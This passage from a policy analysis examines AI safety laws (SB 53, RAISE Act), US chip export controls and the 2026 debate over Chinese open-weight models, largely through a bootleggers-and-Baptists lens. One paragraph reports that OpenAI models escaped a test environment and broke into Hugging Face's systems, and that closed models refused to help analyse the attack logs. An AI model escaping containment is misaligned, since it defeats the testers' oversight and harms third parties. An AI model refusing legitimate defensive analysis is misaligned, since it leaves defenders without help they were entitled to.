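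The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* called the bill much narrower than its predecessor. SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. A smaller developer above the compute threshold has to provide only a basic report, with items such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Developers of both sizes must report serious incidents.

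New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it largely along the lines of California's law.

| Law | Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% |
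| SB 53, signed in 2025 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as legislators passed it | Yes | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as agreed with the governor | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

Open-weight developers can comply with SB 53 without changing how they release models. The law treats publishing weights as one way of deploying a model, so Meta would have to produce the same framework and reports as OpenAI. It contains no shutdown duty and doesn't make the original developer responsible for other people's modifications. A company must explain how it protects its weights from theft, but only for "unreleased" weights, so this requirement doesn't conflict with open release. Developers must also report incidents they discover, and the remaining difference is that open-weight developers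 will discover fewer, since they can't see how people use downloaded copies. The reporting duty is therefore easier for them to meet but less useful to the public.

The rewritten RAISE Act is similar. The ban on releasing dangerous models, which would have mattered most to open developers, was dropped in negotiations with Hochul.

### Did weaker duties buy support?

Anthropic announced its support for SB 53 three days after Wiener's amendments weakened the bill's requirements in early September 2025. The amendments removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made assessments of models in internal use confidential, and removed legal protection for contractors who reported dangers. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the new maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

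The Assembly committee attributed these cuts to opponents' concerns, and Anthropic was not an opponent. Anthropic had also cautiously approved of the much stronger SB 1047, so the weaker duties can't fully explain its support. Other companies' response to the weaker duties was closer to acquiescence. The Chamber of Progress still opposed SB 53 when the committee wrote, and TechNet still wanted amendments, though some groups may not have had time to revise their positions. According to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported*, most technology companies accepted the outcome, especially if it might lead to a federal law, while some put money into election groups that wanted looser rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the RAISE Act after Hochul signed it.

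Under Prediction 3, firms should trade their support for provisions that hurt competitors. The SB 53 amendments mostly lowered costs for every large developer. The one amendment that distinguished large firms from small ones raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which helped smaller rivals. The bill no longer included responsibility for modified copies, the provision with the greatest potential to hold back open models, and no closed company is on record as trying to restore it. This looks like ordinary lobbying for cheaper regulation, much like the companies' requests in Brussels.

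The evidence fits a milder version of the prediction better. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise practices it already followed and hold every covered model to the same standard. A press release from the California State Senate similarly described turning voluntary commitments into law as a way to create "a level playing field". A careful company gains when its competitors can no longer save money by being careless. But this advantage is small if the competitors have made similar commitments, as Meta, Google and OpenAI had by 2025. The advantage is also hard to object to, because any safety rule that works removes an advantage from firms that neglect safety.

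### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture investor who was President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying on X to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company. He said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a reply a week later. He said it made no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and repeated that Anthropic would prefer a national standard. He also listed areas where the company agreed with the Trump administration.

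Amodei's point about SB 53 is nearly right. A smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 operations must still publish the basic report, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. But few start-ups will train anything that large, and for those that do, the paperwork will cost very little compared with training. Sacks's claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible is even weaker. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and Wiener had written SB 1047 before Anthropic backed any version of it. Leicht judged in *Anthropic Against Itself* that SB 53 would probably have passed whatever Anthropic did.

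Sacks has a better argument about what might come next. Leicht describes a strategy Clark outlined, in which governments first require transparency and advocates then use what it reveals to ask for more regulation. Anthropic suggested in its 2024 letter that detailed, prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. Such rules could favour the companies whose methods became the standard, so a light law might be the first step towards a protective one. Leicht doesn't think the strategy is sinister, because anyone who sincerely believes a technology is dangerous will expect more information to strengthen the case for regulating it. A bootlegger and a sincere company would both support transparency first, so the way to tell which Anthropic is would be to look at what it asks for later. Its own draft of a federal law is better evidence of that than SB 53.

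Leicht also argues that Anthropic's distance from the administration put it at risk of losing influence and government business, a risk that Sacks's account leaves out. A company might accept such losses for a large enough commercial advantage, but SB 53 offered very little.

### Open-source developers win changes in 2026

The next disputes in California were about laws written without open developers in mind. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a 2025 children's safety law that requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft have the accounts and staff to comply. But volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, the best-known open-source operating system, and some versions have no central accounts.

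Legislators revised the rules after open-source groups, developers and users objected. The new wording excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. It also makes clear that people who only contribute components are not covered. Colorado took a similar approach. The original rule would have burdened volunteers far more than established companies, much as prediction 3 describes, but the more likely cause is that its drafters had a phone or a Windows computer in mind.

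A second dispute concerned proposed amendments to the California AI Transparency Act. The amendments would have required developers to revoke the licence of anyone who modified their model and failed to meet certain obligations. GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs in asking for a change, because people build on open-source software on the understanding that its licences are normally permanent. They proposed that developers only have to tell users about good practice, as under a European code. Companies that modify and deploy a model would still have to obey the law.

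Slater concludes that a developer's obligations should depend on what it knows and controls. The shutdown duty in SB 1047's final version meets that standard because it covered only copies the developer controlled, but the bill's treatment of modified copies does not. The principle is less helpful when a developer chooses to give up control. For the most capable models, the decision to release may be the only point at which a rule can work.

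Slater also warns that winning such changes takes technical and legal expertise that many open projects lack. GitHub and Hugging Face can pay for that expertise. Volunteers with a good public-interest case may therefore depend on such companies to turn their case into statutory language, as Yandle's Baptists depended on the bootleggers.

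## Export controls on AI chips

State laws such as SB 53 regulate how developers use computing power but don't limit how much they can buy. The main American limit is a set of export controls that has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls don't distinguish between open and closed models. But most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese, so limiting Chinese developers' chips also limits the supply of free competitors to Claude and ChatGPT.

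Anthropic supports the controls, while Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips and has by far the most money at stake, has fought them for years.

### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its main measure, "total processing performance", is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip in 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 15,832. Any chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, and since 2023 some weaker chips have needed one too. Nvidia designed the H20, with a score of 2,368, to stay within the limits.

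The difference matters most for training. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, would take 10,000 H100s about 290 days if each chip achieved 40% of its top speed on 16-bit numbers. The same number of H20s would need more than five years. The H20 is much better at running finished models, which depends more on memory speed. But a Chinese company that gives its weights away doesn't need chips to serve foreign users, who run the model on their own hardware, so the controls affect free models mainly by limiting training.

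Chinese developers have had two ways around the controls. One is smuggling, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The other has been to legally rent time on advanced chips in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains.

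### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It extended chip licensing to nearly the whole world. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained mostly barred. Each of the other countries, such as Poland and India, got a quota of 790 million units of processing performance over three years, or about 50,000 H100s.

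Large American cloud companies could apply for a status that exempted their data centres abroad from the quotas. Companies with this status had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group. The exemption favoured companies like Microsoft over local competitors in the quota countries, broadly in line with prediction 3. Yet Microsoft asked the Trump administration to loosen the rule, arguing that the quotas would push customers towards Chinese suppliers.

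The rule also introduced the first American export control on model weights. A developer would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for trusted companies in allied countries. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone in China could download a better model.

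The only clause that treated open and closed models differently restricted only the closed ones. A closed-model company that wanted to use export law against open competitors would have asked for restrictions on open models instead. In April 2025, Anthropic urged the government to keep the rule and tighten its limits on chips, even though the control on weights would have applied to companies like itself. Nvidia called the rule "misguided".

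On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

Part of the idea returned in November 2026, when BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reported that BIS saw an "unacceptable risk of diversion" in each country. The new rule targets rented computing power and covers five countries instead of more than a hundred.

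### Permission to sell to China

The older controls on China outlasted the diffusion rule, but the Trump administration changed its policy on them several times. In April 2025 it started requiring a licence for the H20. In July, days after Huang met the president, it agreed to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has the same score as the H100, almost seven times that of the H20.

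Under the rule that followed in January 2026, BIS decided on each application separately. Nvidia had to certify that American customers had enough chips, and it could ship no more than half the volume to China that it sold in the United States.

Nvidia then stopped selling AI chips to China, despite US approval. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reported that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter and had left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new board chair, Harvey Jones, on how "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market.

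Senators were investigating purchases by Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore.

### Four bills in Congress

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the bill. By September 2025 its text was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) reports that one supporter summed up the idea as "serve American buyers first".

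Critics disputed both the need for the bill and its scope. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill would also restrict older chips that were designed to comply with earlier controls and posed no threat to national security. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* warned that cutting American chipmakers off from profitable markets would help foreign competitors, and called for narrow, evidence-based controls. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* reported that some officials had pointed out that the Commerce Department could already restrict exports.

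David Sacks, the White House adviser who later accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, urged Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act. According to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*, he argued that China was rapidly reducing its reliance on American chips and that American firms should sell more widely. Congress left the act out of the final defence bill that December.

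GAIN is not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the next defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes all three:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act, also championed by Banks, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad and give Congress 30 days to block licences for others.
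- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and give allied countries 150 days to align their own rules.

WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that the first of these bills was in the Senate's defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and he gave it on the day of Huang's hearing. Congress had not passed the package as of 4 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Opponents of the bills included Tiahrt (2026), whose *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* argued for a defence bill without them to avoid harming the American chip industry.

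Some critics also want the Chip Security Act to be stricter. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that in the version a House committee passed in March 2026, inspections are only one of several methods the Commerce Department could choose, and they need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move anything incriminating beforehand, so Rehman wants random visits, as in nuclear inspections. The department would also have a year before it had to require any tracking. Rehman claims no legal expertise and only assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, but the objection to predictable inspections is sound.

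### Who gains from a smaller Chinese market

| Group | Commercial stake | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Loses sales in China | Opposed the diffusion rule and GAIN |
| Microsoft | Buys scarce chips and rents out computing power | Publicly supported GAIN |
| Amazon | Buys scarce chips and rents out computing power | Reportedly supported GAIN in private |
| Google and Meta | Need large amounts of computing power | No position on GAIN |
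| Anthropic | Needs computing power and competes with Chinese developers | Supported GAIN and the wider controls |
| Chinese chipmakers | Gain customers at home when Nvidia can't sell there | No visible part in the American debate |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Advocacy group with no chips or models to sell | Supported GAIN |

The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had publicly supported the GAIN AI Act, while officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff that they supported it. Reuters relayed the report but could not verify it.

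The cloud companies could gain in two ways. They would wait less for chips if Nvidia had to offer them to American customers first. They also favoured a clause that would let "trusted entities" export chips without a government licence, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025). This clause fits prediction 3 better than most provisions in the AI cases, because a company that runs data centres around the world could move its own chips more easily while its supplier faced new limits.

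Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had no such stake, but its *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025) relies heavily on an economic argument. ARI argued that advanced chips were scarce, that shortages in one stage of production might last until 2028, and that small buyers such as start-ups and universities were served last. GAIN would help American buyers as a group, but it is much less clear that it would help the small ones, because Nvidia could satisfy a duty to serve Americans first by selling everything to Microsoft and Amazon.

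The national security argument came more from senators of both parties. In September 2026, Senate Democrats pressed Trump over chip controls during his meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). At the December hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

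Nvidia has a stake in open models too. Anyone who downloads a free model needs chips to run it, which can increase demand for Nvidia's products. Nvidia also releases its own open models, called Nemotron. Nick Patience, an industry analyst, noted that when a senator complained of left-wing bias in AI models, Huang agreed and offered Nemotron as the answer.

### Anthropic's case, and the suspicion about it

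In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Dario Amodei explained why he supports chip controls. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. China makes few advanced chips, and more capable models take more computation to train, so Amodei concludes that China cannot overtake the United States without American chips. This argument applies whether or not a Chinese developer publishes its models' weights, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the army.

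Amodei's second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Openness does matter to him here, because developers cannot monitor how people use published weights or withdraw them. Chip controls help indirectly, by slowing the training of models that American law can't regulate. He says protecting American AI companies from competition "has never been my goal", and he opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models.

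The same facts are enough to raise the suspicion that Anthropic is protecting its market. If Chinese developers can't buy enough chips, their free models will be worse or arrive later, and customers will have more reason to pay for Claude. Anthropic also needs a lot of computing power, so it gains if chips that would have gone to China stay in the United States. Anthropic is therefore a bootlegger by the definition used here, regardless of what Amodei believes.

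His opposition to a ban on Chinese models is weaker evidence of good faith than it looks. A ban would protect Anthropic only from losing American customers to Chinese models, while chip controls weaken its Chinese competitors everywhere. A company that cared only about profit might well prefer the controls, which are also easier to defend in public.

The history of the controls is more favorable to Anthropic. They began in October 2022, five months before Anthropic released Claude and more than two years before the Chinese company DeepSeek made free Chinese models a serious commercial threat. Anthropic can't have caused the original policy, though it may have helped keep it in place. Its position has also cost it business, since it stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies in 2025. It kept opposing Nvidia's chip sales to China even after Nvidia agreed that November to invest up to $10 billion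 in Anthropic.

Chip controls are also an unreliable way to protect a market. They have no effect on models that people have already downloaded. Amodei himself says that distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, the commercial protection amounts to a few months' lead on each generation of models. That lead could still be worth a lot of money to a company of Anthropic's size, but estimating how much would first require knowing how many customers would accept a free model that is slightly out of date.

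The same figure weakens the argument about misuse. Delaying a Chinese open model by a few months delays its dangers by only a few months. That time is useful only if governments and companies use it to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are a plausible chokepoint because a data centre full of processors is hard to hide, while a model can be copied for free.

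The military argument for controls depends on China being unable to replace American chips. Sacks and Huang have argued that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking by giving local firms a protected market, and they may be right in the long run. The MATCH Act is meant to prevent this by restricting the foreign machines that Chinese factories depend on. It would take years to find out who is right, and until then both sides can cite each new Chinese chip as evidence.

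### When the biggest loser often wins

Nvidia got much of what it wanted in 2025. The administration withdrew the diffusion rule in May and granted H20 licences in July. In December, Congress dropped GAIN and Trump approved H200 sales to China. Banks told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose his bill. None of the groups that wanted stricter controls, which included Anthropic, Microsoft and safety advocates, had comparable success that year.

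GAIN is a poor fit for Andreessen's claim that bootleggers win, because it had both bootleggers and Baptists behind it and failed, as licensing had in 2023. The failure is consistent with prediction 5, which concerns rules with only one kind of backer, but a theory based only on a rule's supporters will not account for it. Stigler's older theory explains it better. The benefits of GAIN would have been spread over every American company that buys chips, while most of the cost would have fallen on Nvidia, which therefore had the strongest reason to fight it. Contrary to prediction 2, Google and Meta took no position, although they stood to gain some of the same priority as Microsoft.

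The original controls fit the model even less well. They have lasted for more than four years under two presidents, though no large American company clearly profited from them at the start. The clearest commercial winners were Chinese chipmakers, who had no part in writing the controls. Counting those chipmakers as the bootleggers would make prediction 1 almost impossible to disprove. A better explanation is that presidents can impose export controls without a vote in Congress, and that national security can win support without business backing.

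Prediction 4 fits Amazon well, if the report of its private support is accurate, and Rehman's concern with inspections matches the attention to enforcement that Yandle expected from Baptists. The prediction fits Anthropic poorly, because Amodei has made the moral case in public for years, annoying both the White House and Nvidia, one of Anthropic's chip suppliers.

Events in late 2026 fit a reversed version of prediction 6, in which a firm stops opposing a rule once it no longer stands to lose from it. Nvidia had already stopped its licensed sales to China and told investors to expect nothing from that market, so a ban on Blackwell sales would cost it little expected revenue. At the hearing, Banks asked Huang why he now said he supported the bill, and Huang said he did not recall the comment. According to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America, Nvidia had privately told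 Representative Bill Foster that the tracking in his Chip Security Act was technically feasible while the industry opposed the bill. Days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to install its own tracking software.

The scandal is the more obvious reason for the change. Senators from both parties had spent weeks hearing about smuggled chips. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Scott had not publicly supported the three bills before the day of the hearing. Nothing on record suggests that Anthropic or the cloud companies changed his mind. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he fails to appear on 17 December.

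Nvidia's opposition doesn't show that the controls are wise, because a company that loses billions of dollars in sales to a rule will object just as strongly whether the rule is good or bad. Anthropic's support likewise doesn't show that the controls are a scheme. But Nvidia's long run of success in opposing them does show that firms with an interest in restricting Chinese AI had far less control over American policy than those who accuse them of being bootleggers assume.

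## The 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Chip controls can slow the training of Chinese models, but American companies can still download the finished ones. In the summer of 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Officials in Washington were weighing restrictions on Chinese models, and about 270 companies and other organisations eventually signed a letter defending open weights. Anthropic did not sign it, but OpenAI and Google did, even though both mostly sell closed models.

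None of the three closed-model companies publicly asked for a ban, though they should have welcomed restrictions on free competitors if they behaved as Andreessen described. Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban, but it said one would be a mistake. Anthropic did ask for other measures that could weaken its Chinese competitors, and most of the dispute about its motives concerns those measures.

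### Cheap models and talk of sanctions

Many American businesses already ran Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, lists several. Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, and Anysphere built a model for its coding tool, Cursor, on a version of Kimi. A federal website also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. In October, the three most-used models on OpenRouter, an AI model marketplace, were all Chinese, though one marketplace is a small sample.

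Much of the appeal of Chinese open-weight models is their low price. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) points out that any company with servers can host a model whose weights are public. Competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it, and can charge for the model as well as the computing.

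In April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused China of stealing American AI companies' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". On 8 July *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper 2026) relayed a report that the government was unhappy about American companies turning to Chinese models. Two weeks later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction foreign developers that stole from American companies through distillation. He also hinted at pressure on those developers' customers, saying "You can't use counterfeit goods" (quoted in OODA Loop's *China's 'AI for All' Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*).

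Officials mixed several complaints that would justify different rules. A rule against theft would cover only models trained on stolen outputs. If the worry is hacking or biological weapons, the rule should cover any sufficiently capable model, including American ones. A rule against dependence on China would cover harmless Chinese models too.

China's government had its own doubts about open release. Reuters reported on 7 July that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) by FDD, a Washington think tank. FDD saw this as a sign of growing concern about the models' hacking abilities.

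### The letter of 24 July

On Friday 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and 19 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026). OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and a later copy lists about 270, including Amazon (Microsoft, 2026). Willison credits Microsoft with organising the letter, while Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

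The signatories argue that open weights widen access, because start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect more competition among developers and among sellers of chips, cloud computing and applications. Customers also gain control, because a company that holds the weights can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model and avoid depending on one supplier.

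Their argument about security is more contentious. They accept that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

An incident that month supports part of this. OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios, closed commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs because of security concerns, so Hugging Face used open models on its own machines. The incident shows that defenders sometimes need a model that nobody else can restrict. But attackers need one too, so it doesn't establish which side benefits more from open release.

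The signatories of the letter defend open weights in general and don't mention China, but the restrictions under discussion concerned Chinese models, and a government could ban Kimi without banning Llama. Most of the best open models were Chinese, so such a ban would still have removed much of what the signatories' customers used. Its effect on the signatories would have depended on what they sold.

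| Kind of signatory | Examples | What it sells | Likely effect of a ban on Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Processors that run models | Less demand for chips to run free models |
| Cloud and hosting companies | Microsoft, Amazon, Together AI | Computing power and hosted models | Fewer cheap models to host |
| Open-weight developers | Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Products and services around their own models | Fewer competitors, but a precedent for restricting open weights |
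| Application companies | Replit, DoorDash, Perplexity | Software and services that use models | Higher costs |
| Closed-model developers | OpenAI, Google | Access to closed models | Fewer cheap competitors |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Stakes in start-ups | Higher costs for many of their companies |
| Non-profits | EleutherAI, the Linux Foundation | No competing commercial models | Fewer models to study and build on |

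Axios suggested that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. That works well for chip makers, hosts and application companies. DoorDash, for example, was using Chinese models, and two House committees were investigating it and other companies for doing so. One of the others was Anysphere, whose eventual owner, SpaceX, also appears on the longer list.

The rule works badly for OpenAI and Google. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a ban would have reduced the pressure on its prices. It signed late and didn't commit to releasing anything, so its signature is weak evidence of enthusiasm. Google also rents out computing power, so it can earn money from open models. But nobody forced either company to sign. If they had wanted the ban badly, they could have stayed silent and let the government act.

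Besides signing, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July with more than 25 other companies to seek regulatory support for open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It had also invested about $800 million in Reflection, an American start-up, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. If American companies switch from Kimi to Beam, Nvidia gains as an investor and can still supply the chips.

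### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement that also argued for chip controls. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories about access and customer control, and about competition for at least some uses. He argued that banning Chinese models in American businesses would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models.

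He also conceded that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition". Amodei and his critics therefore agree about who would gain, but disagree about whether Anthropic was seeking that gain. The White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The suspicion was easy to believe because Anthropic had never released an open-weight model.

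Amodei proposed three other measures. He wanted governments to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, act against "industrial-scale distillation", and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it had alignment problems, such as pursuing aims its developers did not intend. He spoke well of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thought testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate because AI-designed biological weapons would threaten it too.

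He did not accept the signatories' claims about security. His main example was biology, where a capable model might soon help someone use widely available materials to turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. He treated this as a question for testing and did not claim to know the answer.

### Would his measures spoil open models?

Two days later, Masnick (2026) rejected this defence on the technology site Techdirt in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, a headline that continued "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." He argued that open models could become basic infrastructure for software, much as Linux did for the internet, and that restrictions would leave other countries to supply it.

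Open models are useful partly because people can download them, change them and run them privately at low cost. None of Amodei's measures would take these features away from a model that is already public, but they could make future open models less capable or stop some from being released.

Chip controls do the first of these by slowing Chinese developers' training, so this part of Masnick's charge is a fair description of their effect. But the controls don't limit what Meta or Reflection can train and publish, and they restrict closed Chinese models just as much as open ones.

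The effect of action against distillation is harder to judge. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, can save a developer a lot of computation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model uses 30 billion parameters for each token and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations. Further training on 10 billion tokens of Claude's answers would take 1.8 × 10^21 operations, or 1/1,500 as many. The developer still has to train a good base model first, but can then improve it without many more chips.

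In June Anthropic wrote to the Senate Banking Committee accusing Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" against it. Masnick says it is nonsense to call this theft. He compares distillation to reading, and points out that Anthropic itself built a library of pirated books, for which it paid authors a $1.5 billion settlement. He also doubts the claim that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 only shortly before and the model had been offline for nearly three weeks of that time.

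The pirated books make Anthropic an awkward complainant, but they don't determine whether a government should act. Masnick's doubts about Kimi K3 also weaken the claim in his headline. If Chinese developers rely little on distillation, stopping it will do little harm to open models. It would do serious harm only if those developers depend on American companies' work more than he allows.

Anthropic's commercial interest is more direct here than in any of its other requests, since a model that imitates Claude competes with Claude. Yet the signatories and Amodei are close on the principle. The signatories call distillation a widely used technique and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction, and Amodei adopted almost the same words. Deciding what is unlawful is harder. A narrow rule could punish the use of fake accounts to collect outputs, while a broad one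 could also catch American open-weight developers that use distillation. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, suggests that closed developers could sell American open-weight developers the right to distil their models. This would keep the technique legal in the United States, but the companies with the most to lose from it would set the terms.

Anthropic acted without waiting for a law. In October, according to Zhou, it announced defences that had cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract from its models by 90 to 99%. It stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, banned tens of thousands of accounts and built a system to detect bulk extraction, with a false-positive rate that it put below 0.1%. If that rate applied to accounts, the system could still wrongly flag up to 1,000 of every million legitimate customers. Anthropic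 acknowledged that it lost revenue and risked disrupting honest users. Sacks suggested that such defences could reduce the need for government action.

Mandatory testing could restrict open models more than closed ones, even if both faced the same tests. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so a regulator who wants to know what an attacker could do must test the model without them. The developer of a closed model can still police its users, so the same model might pass as a closed product but fail if its weights were released.

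A testing rule could therefore work as a ban on open release for the most capable models. Masnick's headline is closest to the truth here, though the ban would follow from a dangerous ability found in testing. Much depends on what counts as "sufficiently capable" and how much risk a regulator accepts. Better safety methods could also help. Amodei cites research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, which may make open models safer, and Hedlin wants the United States to develop ways of removing dangerous abilities before release.

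American testing rules also cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing untested weights in China. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* proposes common technical standards and authorised auditors for all models, including open Chinese ones. Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host models that these auditors have not certified. The ban would affect businesses that use hosted models, such as Airbnb, more than criminals who run models on their own hardware.

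### A lag of four to seven months

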